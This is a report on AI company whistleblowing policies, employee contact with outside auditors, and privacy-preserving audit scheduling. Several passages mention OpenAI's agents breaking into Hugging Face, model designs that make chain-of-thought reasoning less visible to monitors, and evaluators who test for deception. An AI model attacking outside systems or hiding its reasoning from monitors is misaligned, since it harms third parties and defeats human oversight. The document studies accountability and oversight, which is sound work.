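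OpenAI's new policy also leaves some doubt about whether it covers lying to auditors, the subject that matters most to them. FLI's survey asked whether each company's policy explicitly covers misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes, but OpenAI did not select that option. Lying to an auditor could still count as misconduct if it broke a law or another company policy. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding such statements to the policy's list of examples.

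### Channels at the other companies

At Anthropic, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside platform. Under the policy published in December 2025, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to another executive, the company's president. So the person responsible for following the framework also receives complaints that Anthropic has broken it. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. FLI still gave the policy no points for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

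Meta told FLI that it was developing a similar procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. All reports would go to the chief AI officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance group. Including the chief AI officer makes sense when the report is about a danger he has overlooked, but much less sense when the complaint is that he ignored a warning in order to release a model on time.

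FLI also questions whether Meta's practice matches its written rules. Meta used a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her memoir is not an internal safety report, but the case may still make employees less willing to trust the new procedure.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Google DeepMind reported the strictest deadlines. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may take the matter to a regulator or another outside party. It also said its whistleblowing team includes AI experts.

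xAI reported no deadlines and no technical measures to protect the identity of anonymous whistleblowers. It covered only breaches of the law. These answers came before SB 53 took effect, so they may be out of date.

### How far to trust the ratings

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). It rates each of 29 features from 0 to 10 and groups them into five categories, which count equally towards the overall average.

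| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. FLI gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy lets Compliance ask an anonymous employee questions through the reporting line. A score of 10 there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google. FLI also gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, which Google says it does.

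Meta's apparent improvement is also doubtful. FLI gives a score of 0 where it has no information, and Meta answered the 2026 survey but does not appear in the 2025 one, so its score may have risen only because FLI learned more about its channel. Google's high score also relies on its own answers. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

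Most usefully for auditors, FLI found no evidence that any of these companies measures how well its channel works, has an outside body certify it, or keeps reports in a secure system with a complete audit trail. The companies may do some of this privately. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy, and AIWI notes that Anthropic once shared some information about use of the channel in a review with METR. An auditor could ask every company for the same information and report any refusal.

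### What the number of reports reveals

A company that receives few reports may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. Suppose one company has 100 problems in a year and staff report 10 of them, while another has 10 problems and staff report them all. Both receive 10 reports. If the first company's staff came to trust the channel and reported half of the problems, the company would receive 50 reports and look worse.

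The largest study of the question suggests that more reports are usually a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, and measured how much staff used each system by the number of reports. According to AIWI, companies with more reports tended to have fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and to pay smaller amounts.

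A well-managed company may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer rules, so the study does not establish that the reports prevented the fines. In that case, adding a hotline to a badly managed company would achieve little. Fines and lawsuits also reflect only the misconduct that authorities or plaintiffs discovered, and they miss dangers that break no law. The finding is still a good reason for an auditor not to praise a company for an empty report log.

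An auditor can learn more by comparing the log with problems found in other ways. If auditors find ten serious safety failures and staff had reported only one of them to anyone, employees either missed the other nine or kept quiet. An anonymous survey could help show which. The share of reports made anonymously is also informative, though a high share could mean either that staff fear their managers or that they trust the anonymous line.

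### Whether to report internally first

Internal reporting is often the fastest way to fix a problem. A manager who learns of a dangerous flaw can delay a release the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to find someone who understands the test. OpenAI similarly argues that people inside the company have more context, so its policy recommends that staff raise most safety concerns in ordinary discussions. Internal reporting also keeps details of dangerous capabilities among people already allowed to know them.

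The main argument against internal channels is that the company investigates itself. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid them, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not tell the government. AIWI adds that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using legal privilege to keep discussions of a report secret. Privilege could prevent auditors, as well as courts, from seeing how a complaint was handled, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR already excludes privileged material.

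An employee who reports only internally can also lose legal protection. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still covers internal reports at listed companies, but it does not double back pay as Dodd-Frank does.

According to AIWI, 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Most whistleblowers start internally anyway, so this figure makes the added risk look larger than it is. Among people who won SEC awards, 75 percent reported internally first. If the same share holds for all whistleblowers, retaliation is about six times as common among those who report internally first (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). But the award winners all eventually reported outside their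 company, so the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher. If it is 90 percent, retaliation is only about twice as common. Still, some extra risk is almost unavoidable, since a company cannot deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why an independent appeal would help. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The employees said they were punished for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against relying on companies to supervise themselves. As with OpenAI's earlier disputed dismissals, outsiders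 cannot tell who is right. OpenAI's policy allows no appeal outside management, so colleagues have to take one side's word for it.

Whether the engineer should first report internally or to the authorities depends mainly on who already knows. If she thinks senior managers have never seen the 12-in-100 result, telling them is probably the quickest way to get it corrected. If they ordered the gentler test to hide it, reporting internally would mostly alert them that she knows. OpenAI's policy lets her go straight to the authorities without notifying the company. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even internally, because she can't take the report back once her managers know who she is.

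## What may employees tell outside auditors?

An evaluator who works inside an AI company sits near employees who know what an audit might miss. Company policy and the evaluator's contract mostly determine what those employees may tell the evaluator. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how much employees can lose if they and their employer understand these rules differently.

### The Hugging Face investigation

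After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company agreed to let METR investigate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the investigation's scope caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. He describes himself as the main technical contact.

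Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor who was then chief scientist of Redwood Research. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first invited them for only two days, then invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) There was so much material to read that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With so little time, the team would have found it very useful to have an employee tell them which logs mattered.

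OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The company could redact any other non-public information, though it and METR (2026) worked together on wording to describe the redactions. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. A colleague, Mikita Balesni, was in touch with Greenblatt about a different matter. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which people can read to check what a model is doing. Some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid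 such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff it was investigating the leak.

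OpenAI's security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

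Each of the three researchers gives a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

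On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside auditors, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

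OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (AP, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ). It also released a staff memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

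OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, which policies they broke or what evidence it has. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. It is also not publicly known who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the publication. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true. A policy might forbid staff to discuss model designs on a private app, even with an evaluator the company has invited. A researcher whose job was to help that evaluator could then break the policy without meaning harm, and OpenAI could truthfully say he had mishandled sensitive information.

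The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because Korbak says they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose 90 percent of leakers and 60 percent of innocent researchers use them. If investigators think someone has a 10 percent chance of being a leaker, finding disappearing messages should raise their estimate only to about 14 percent. But the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers, so anyone who talks to an auditor this way gives up a possible defence.

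In November, when OpenAI announced its next round of outside assessments, all three criticised the terms. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Balesni wrote that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He had asked colleagues why, since Sam Altman had already promised auditors access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer.

### Whom evaluators may talk to

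Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR's team at Anthropic fits this description fairly well. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with it as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Employees are still not allowed to share the categories of information Anthropic excluded, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs).

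Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic now plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

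OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, in a pilot that OpenAI made public in October. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce, two research groups that test models for deception and similar behaviour, set out more detailed conditions.

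| Agreement | Length | Which staff may talk | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not stated | All, except on excluded subjects | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (monitoring pilot) | Three weeks | Not stated | OpenAI redacted some findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, others after Apollo informs OpenAI | Redactions, plus a special rule for what employees say |
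| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

The main difference is the default when nobody has given specific permission. An Anthropic employee may talk to METR unless the subject is on the excluded list. At OpenAI, if someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list knows that OpenAI left out a test in which a model deceived its users. OpenAI would learn of her approach before Apollo learned about the test. An Anthropic engineer with the same information could walk over to METR's desks and speak to its staff directly.

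Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved. Its announcement, quoted by ITPro, promised discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", who can explain the work best but may also have the most reason to defend it.

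Anthropic's terms would not have settled the October dispute either. OpenAI was trying to protect the design of its models, and Anthropic withholds architectures from METR because it considers them especially likely to leak. Yet a new design could make a model harder to monitor. One solution would be to let staff describe a design's effects but not how it works. An engineer could then tell METR that a new model writes down only half as much of its reasoning as the old one, without explaining how the company achieved this. It is unclear whether Anthropic's terms allow this kind of disclosure.

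### Why companies want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to control these conversations. Stealing a model's weights requires copying very large files, but an employee can reveal the central idea of a new architecture in a few sentences, and the company cannot take it back. Trade secret law is another reason, since it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that let its staff discuss designs on private apps might find it harder to sue a competitor that stole one.

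Evaluators also work with several competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Someone who knows four companies' secrets could reveal one by accident, for example by asking one company about a technique that only a rival uses.

Outsiders may also try to steal secrets from the evaluator. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In February, METR (2026) explained that its precautions include letting researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see.

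These are strong reasons to restrict who learns about architectures, but much weaker reasons to hide a bad test result or a skipped safety review, because neither would be much use to a competitor. Apollo's agreement partly reflects this difference. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

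### Aschenbrenner's document

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 involved a similar disagreement. Early reports did not make clear what he and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher dismissed with him, had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would require, removed what he thought was sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had fired him partly because of a security memo he sent to the board. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his firing.

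Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say that they removed the secrets before sharing a document. Even if they did, an employee and a company may disagree about what is secret. A researcher might consider a planning date harmless because executives discuss such dates in public, while the company might not want competitors to know which date it really plans for. If they discover this disagreement only after the document has been shared, the employee alone bears the consequences.

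### Trade secret immunity and private auditors

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and those that don't cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act. An auditor can easily check whether a company's agreements include this notice.

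METR, Apollo and commercial audit firms are not government officials, so the immunity does not normally cover what an employee tells them. But the act allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that she gave the secret to an auditor who was going to pass it on to the state. The act also doesn't say that the lawyer who receives a disclosure must be the employee's own, so an audit firm might appoint a lawyer to receive reports. However, that lawyer could not safely assume that she may share the secret with the firm's engineers, whose expertise would be needed to understand it. An employee who relied on either argument would be taking a considerable risk.

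Even someone who goes to a lawyer may have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The court did not yet know what was in the documents or whether he had used them for any other purpose.

Under this rule, an OpenAI engineer who suspects that the company broke the law could give a trade secret in confidence to investigators working for California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and have immunity. She would not have immunity if she gave it to METR, even though METR probably understands the technology better. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested models without adequate safeguards. His complaint accuses the company of answering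 subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

The immunity probably would not have saved the three researchers' jobs in any case. It protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret, but OpenAI dismissed the researchers and, as far as is publicly known, has not sued them. The retaliation laws described earlier determine whether a dismissal is lawful, and the main Californian ones do not list private auditors among the people an employee may report to.

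### Rules to agree before an audit

The law does not give employees the freedom to share company secrets with outside auditors, but a company can, because an employee who shares a secret with its owner's consent is not misusing it. Companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could ask for this consent in their contracts.

Written permission to speak should specify what employees may discuss, with whom, and by what means. Korbak had an official role, and Balesni says he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt, so both had some permission. The trouble seems to have been over what they could say and where. If OpenAI had told them in writing to use only Slack, Korbak would have known the risk of using Signal, and the company would have had a complete record of what he sent. A written rule would not have helped Wang, because the reason she reports had nothing to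 do with auditors. A company-owned channel is also unsuitable for an employee who wants to accuse her manager, because the company can read it.

An employee speaking to an outside auditor needs a private interview. The day before Anthropic announced its new access, METR proposed that AI companies allow such interviews. The auditor would choose whom to interview, no manager would attend, and the company would not learn what each person said. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, an outside investigation gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, Transformer reported.

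Apollo needs an attestation from OpenAI before it publishes an employee's unconfirmed statement, which makes privacy harder to maintain. If only three people attended a meeting, asking the company to confirm what happened there may reveal that one of them talked. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused an attestation, but this helps readers, not the employee. It would be safer for her if the auditor treated her statement as a lead and looked for documents, perhaps as part of a random check that hides the reason for the request. Private interviews would have made little difference to Korbak, whose contact with METR was not secret, but they could help the former colleagues who, he says, are now afraid to talk to third parties.

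For subjects such as architecture, the company and the auditor could name one or two people on the audit team who may hear the details. These people would hear them in the company's offices and tell the rest of the team only what they mean for safety. This would have helped most with the suspicion that design secrets had reached Greenblatt. The researchers could have discussed designs with him if he had been a named recipient, and would otherwise have known to take the subject to someone else. But the company would probably want to approve the recipients, as OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, and might reject anyone likely to ask difficult questions. The contract should therefore allow the company to object only on the grounds of security risks and conflicts of interest.

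According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including material the public cannot see. Transluce may also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This safeguard is useful if managers are keeping something from the board, but less useful if the board already knows.

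A log of redactions would show what the company removed from a report, at least by category, and whether the evaluator agreed. Some evaluators already do part of this. METR states in its reports on the Hugging Face incident and the four-company pilot that it has flagged all important cuts. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. A log would probably not have prevented the October dismissals, which concerned private conversations rather than a published report, but it could have given staff examples of what OpenAI considers too sensitive to share.

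Written reasons for dismissal would have made the most difference to the dispute. The company would state which rule the employee broke, when and how, and give an independent reviewer a copy with the evidence. thezvi, although sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish such details, but it could still give them to the employee and the reviewer. A company has little incentive to volunteer them, however. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. The duty to give reasons should therefore be in company policy before any dispute begins, and the auditor should hear promptly when the company dismisses one of the auditor's contacts.

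Such a document could have shown whether Korbak lost his job because of what he told METR, because he used Signal to do it, or for some unrelated reason. If Signal was the problem, his former colleagues could safely keep answering METR's questions on Slack. As long as they don't know, their safest option is to say as little as possible to any auditor.

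## How can a report trigger an audit without exposing the reporter?

A confidential channel hides a reporter's name, but the auditor can still expose her by acting on her report. Suppose the engineer who knows about the unpublished biology test writes to an outside auditor, and two days later the auditor asks the company for that test. Only five people knew about it, so even without seeing her message, the company can infer that one of them has probably talked.

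The more closely audits follow reports, the more they reveal about who reported. An auditor who ignored every report would expose nobody, but reporting would then be pointless. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to balance acting on reports with protecting the people who make them, and nuclear inspectors have long had to do this in practice.

### Why investigators should sometimes act without a report

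*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a game between an investigator, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness if an investigation takes place.

Suppose only one engineer knows about a cancelled safety test, and a manager warns her that he will ruin her career if investigators ever come. If investigators come only after a report, she can be sure of avoiding punishment by keeping quiet. If she does, the manager never has to carry out his threat, so he loses nothing by making it.

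Now suppose investigators come 80 percent of the time after a report and 30 percent of the time without one. Silence no longer keeps her safe, and reporting raises her risk of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100. To keep his threat credible, the manager also has to punish her in the 30 percent of cases where investigators come even though she stayed silent. He then loses a loyal engineer and perhaps faces a lawsuit.

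Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an investigator who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them. The investigator has to act sometimes without a report, and sometimes not act on one, so that an investigation doesn't reveal that someone reported. They also show that investigators can learn from reports they cannot verify if they account for how their own policy affects who dares to report. If reports stop after an auditor starts reacting to each one immediately, the reason may be intimidation rather than better conduct.

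Experiments with staff surveys support the idea that deniability encourages reporting. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. In one version, the system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints regardless of what workers said, so a recorded complaint no longer proved that a worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 percent, from 1.5 to about 6 percent of workers, and reports of threatening behaviour rose from 9.9 to about 14 percent.

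Randomness encourages honest reports more when the survey system adds it than when the worker does. In a traditional "randomised response" survey, a worker might toss a coin in private and answer "yes" on heads regardless of the truth. Chassang and Zehnder argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that this works no better than asking directly, since a frightened worker can ignore the coin and answer "no". She gains much less by lying if the system randomly records some "no" answers as complaints.

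Random audits may encourage reports in a similar way. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Muço, 2019) studied Brazilian municipalities that the federal government chose by lottery for anti-corruption audits. As soon as the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. The increase was about 5 percentage points in the most corrupt third of municipalities and 2 points in the least corrupt third. Brazil had no specific whistleblower protection law, so better legal protection cannot explain the change.

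Complaints may have risen because the lottery had already given the auditors a reason to come, which gave complainants cover. People may also have thought that somebody would finally listen, and some may have complained to damage the mayor. Muço also considers whether wrongdoers were confessing early in the hope of lower fines, but anonymous complaints rose too, and those could hardly earn anyone leniency. Either of the first two explanations would be a reason for an AI auditor to announce the audit to all staff and tell them how to get in touch.

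### A limit on what the company can infer

An auditor still needs to know how much randomness is enough to protect the reporter. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) answers this with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any single piece of data behind it.

In the model, an auditor oversees several targets, which could be companies or teams within one company. In each round, the auditor collects new reports and picks one target to audit. After the audit, earlier reports about that target no longer count. The model assumes that the company under suspicion sees the full record of which targets were audited and when. The company also knows the auditor's method, including all its settings, and every report except whether one particular employee filed hers. Real companies know less, so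 a guarantee that holds against a company that knows this much also holds against them.

Let R be the stream of reports that includes hers, and R′ the same stream without it. M is the auditor's method, which turns reports into an audit record, and A is any set of possible records. The guarantee is that

|Pr[M(R) ∈ A] − Pr[M(R′) ∈ A]| ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, her report can change the probability of any outcome the company might observe by at most 10 percentage points, whether that outcome is a single audit or a pattern over many rounds.

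The company may use any rule it likes to decide from the record whether she reported. Suppose the rule accuses her with probability a if she did report and with probability b if she did not. The guarantee means that a − b cannot exceed δ. If the company starts out thinking that the chance she reported is 50 percent, its verdict is correct with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b) ≤ ½ + δ/2.

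With δ = 0.1, the audit record can therefore raise the accuracy of the company's guess from 50 percent to at most 55 percent. The improvement is smaller if the company starts out more confident. If it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she reported, it will be right 90 percent of the time by assuming that she didn't, and the record can raise this to at most 91 percent.

These figures are averages, and an unlucky employee can come under much more suspicion. Suppose some pattern of audits occurs 15 percent of the time if she reported and 5 percent if she did not, which δ = 0.1 allows. If the pattern occurs, a company that began with a 10 percent suspicion that she reported should raise it to 25 percent. The guarantee even allows a pattern that occurs 10 percent of the time after a report and never otherwise, which would expose her completely. An auditor who promises employees a δ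 of 0.1 should explain this to them, because a manager may retaliate without being certain.

### Why a few random audits are not enough

The simplest way to obscure the link between a report and an audit is to follow the reports most of the time and pick a target at random otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that this hardly works. They call this method randomised response too, but here the auditor does the randomising, so a frightened employee cannot undo it.

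Suppose an auditor chooses among five targets, each with a 20 percent chance of an audit when there are no reports. Then one employee reports the second target. If the auditor picks at random with probability p and otherwise picks the most-reported target, the second target's chance becomes (1 − p) + p/5, an increase of 0.8 × (1 − p). If one report may raise a target's chance by at most 0.1, p must be at least 0.875, so the auditor can follow the reports in at most one round out of eight.

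When the auditor picks at random, four picks out of five miss the most-reported target. The method therefore misses it at least 0.875 × 0.8 = 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for chance alone. The true figure may be worse, since the setting that Richter and Kusner can prove safe for any number of rounds misses about 78 percent of the time. The error rate is the same whether the leading target has one more report than the others or a hundred more, so the auditor would mostly ignore even a large number of reports.

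### Noisy running counts

Their better method randomizes the report counts instead of the choice of target. The auditor counts the reports about each target since its last audit, adds random noise to each count, and audits the target with the highest noisy total. That target's count then restarts from zero with fresh noise. A single report changes a count by only one, which the noise easily hides, but the auditor will usually still choose a target that leads by 50 reports.

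A report stays in the count until the auditor examines that target, so if the auditor drew new noise each round, a company that watched many decisions could average the noise out. To prevent this over T rounds, the noise would have to grow with the square root of T. With δ = 0.1, each count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 40 reports over 100 rounds and 126 over 1,000.

Richter and Kusner use a more efficient technique from earlier work on private counting. It spreads each report over the current and later rounds with shrinking weights (1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on), adds noise, and then applies the same weights again, which turns the reports back into an ordinary running count. The noise now has to hide only the weighted version of a report, whose size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After k rounds the squared weight is roughly proportional to 1/k,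 so over T rounds the sum grows like log T and the noise like √log T.

With δ = 0.1, the standard deviation of each random draw rises only from 6.3 reports for 100 rounds to 7.2 for 1,000. Some noise from earlier draws carries over, so after 100 rounds the total noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 10 reports, a quarter of what the simpler approach needs.

| Method, with five targets | How often it misses the most-reported target | How far one report can shift the odds |
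|---|---|---|
| Always audit the most-reported target | Never | At least 80 points |
| Pick purely at random | 80% | Not at all |
| Mix of the two, δ = 0.1 | At least 70% | 10 points |
| Noisy counts, δ = 0.1, after 100 rounds | Nearly 80% with a lead of one report, under 5% with a lead of 32 | 10 points |

Richter and Kusner tested the methods in two simulations. The first simulated a single decision with between 5 and 200 targets, where one target had some reports and the rest had none. The noisy counts missed that target less often as its number of reports grew, while the mixed method barely improved. The second ran for 1,000 rounds with 50 targets and δ = 0.1. One target received an average of one report per round, and the others received an average of 0.2 each. The noisy counts performed close to an auditor who always followed the reports, while the mixed method left many more reports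 waiting. Both simulations used artificial reports because the researchers could not get data from real audits.

### Few companies and few reports

The simulated auditor received about 11 reports per round, while an AI auditor may get only a handful in a year. Even if the auditor made just one decision, δ = 0.1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about four reports to each count, which would usually hide a single truthful message from an engineer.

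This limit follows from the guarantee itself, so better mathematics cannot remove it. If one report may change the chance of any audit by at most 10 percentage points, it can raise the chance that the auditor visits the right team from 20 percent to at most 30 percent. Allowing δ = 0.5 would let one report raise that chance to 70 percent, but the company's guess about who reported could then be right up to 75 percent of the time. Noisy counts are useful when many people report the same problem, but insiders are valuable to AI audits mainly because a single one can reveal what the company has hidden.

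The shortage of targets is a smaller problem because, as Richter and Kusner point out, a target can be a team, a product line or a safety process as well as a company. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and each can choose its own auditor, so perhaps only a regulator could choose among the companies. But an auditor at one company could choose among its 30 or 40 technical teams, although this would divide the few reports among even more targets.

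If one person sends k reports, the limit on the company's improvement rises from δ/2 to kδ/2. Four reports with δ = 0.1 could raise the company's chance of guessing correctly from 50 percent to 70 percent. To keep that chance at or below 55 percent for someone who might report four times, the auditor would have to set δ at 0.025, which takes about four times as much noise. Treating her follow-up messages as part of one report would be better, but the auditor can do that only if it knows they come from the same person.

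The counts also give every report the same weight, so a vague complaint about a rushed meeting matters as much as a detailed account of a concealed test. Giving the detailed account five times the weight would require five times as much noise to hide it. An audit also clears the count, so if the auditor visits the right team but misses the problem, the report no longer counts and the engineer would have to take the risk of reporting again.

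The model also assumes that the auditor keeps reports secret from the company. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would make this difficult, because OpenAI would find out if an employee it had not approved contacted Apollo. Adding noise to later audits cannot protect a reporter whose name the company already knows.

Where reports are rare, a random schedule that ignores them is probably a better choice. Suppose an auditor examines one of 12 teams each month, in random order. The order does not depend on reports, so δ is zero for the choice of team, and every team gets a visit within the year. A report affects only what the auditor looks for on arrival. The drawback is that a report made in early January would wait about six months on average. A team that has had its visit would also know that it would not be visited again until the next year, so the auditor should add a few extra visits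 at random.

### Hiding what the auditor is looking for

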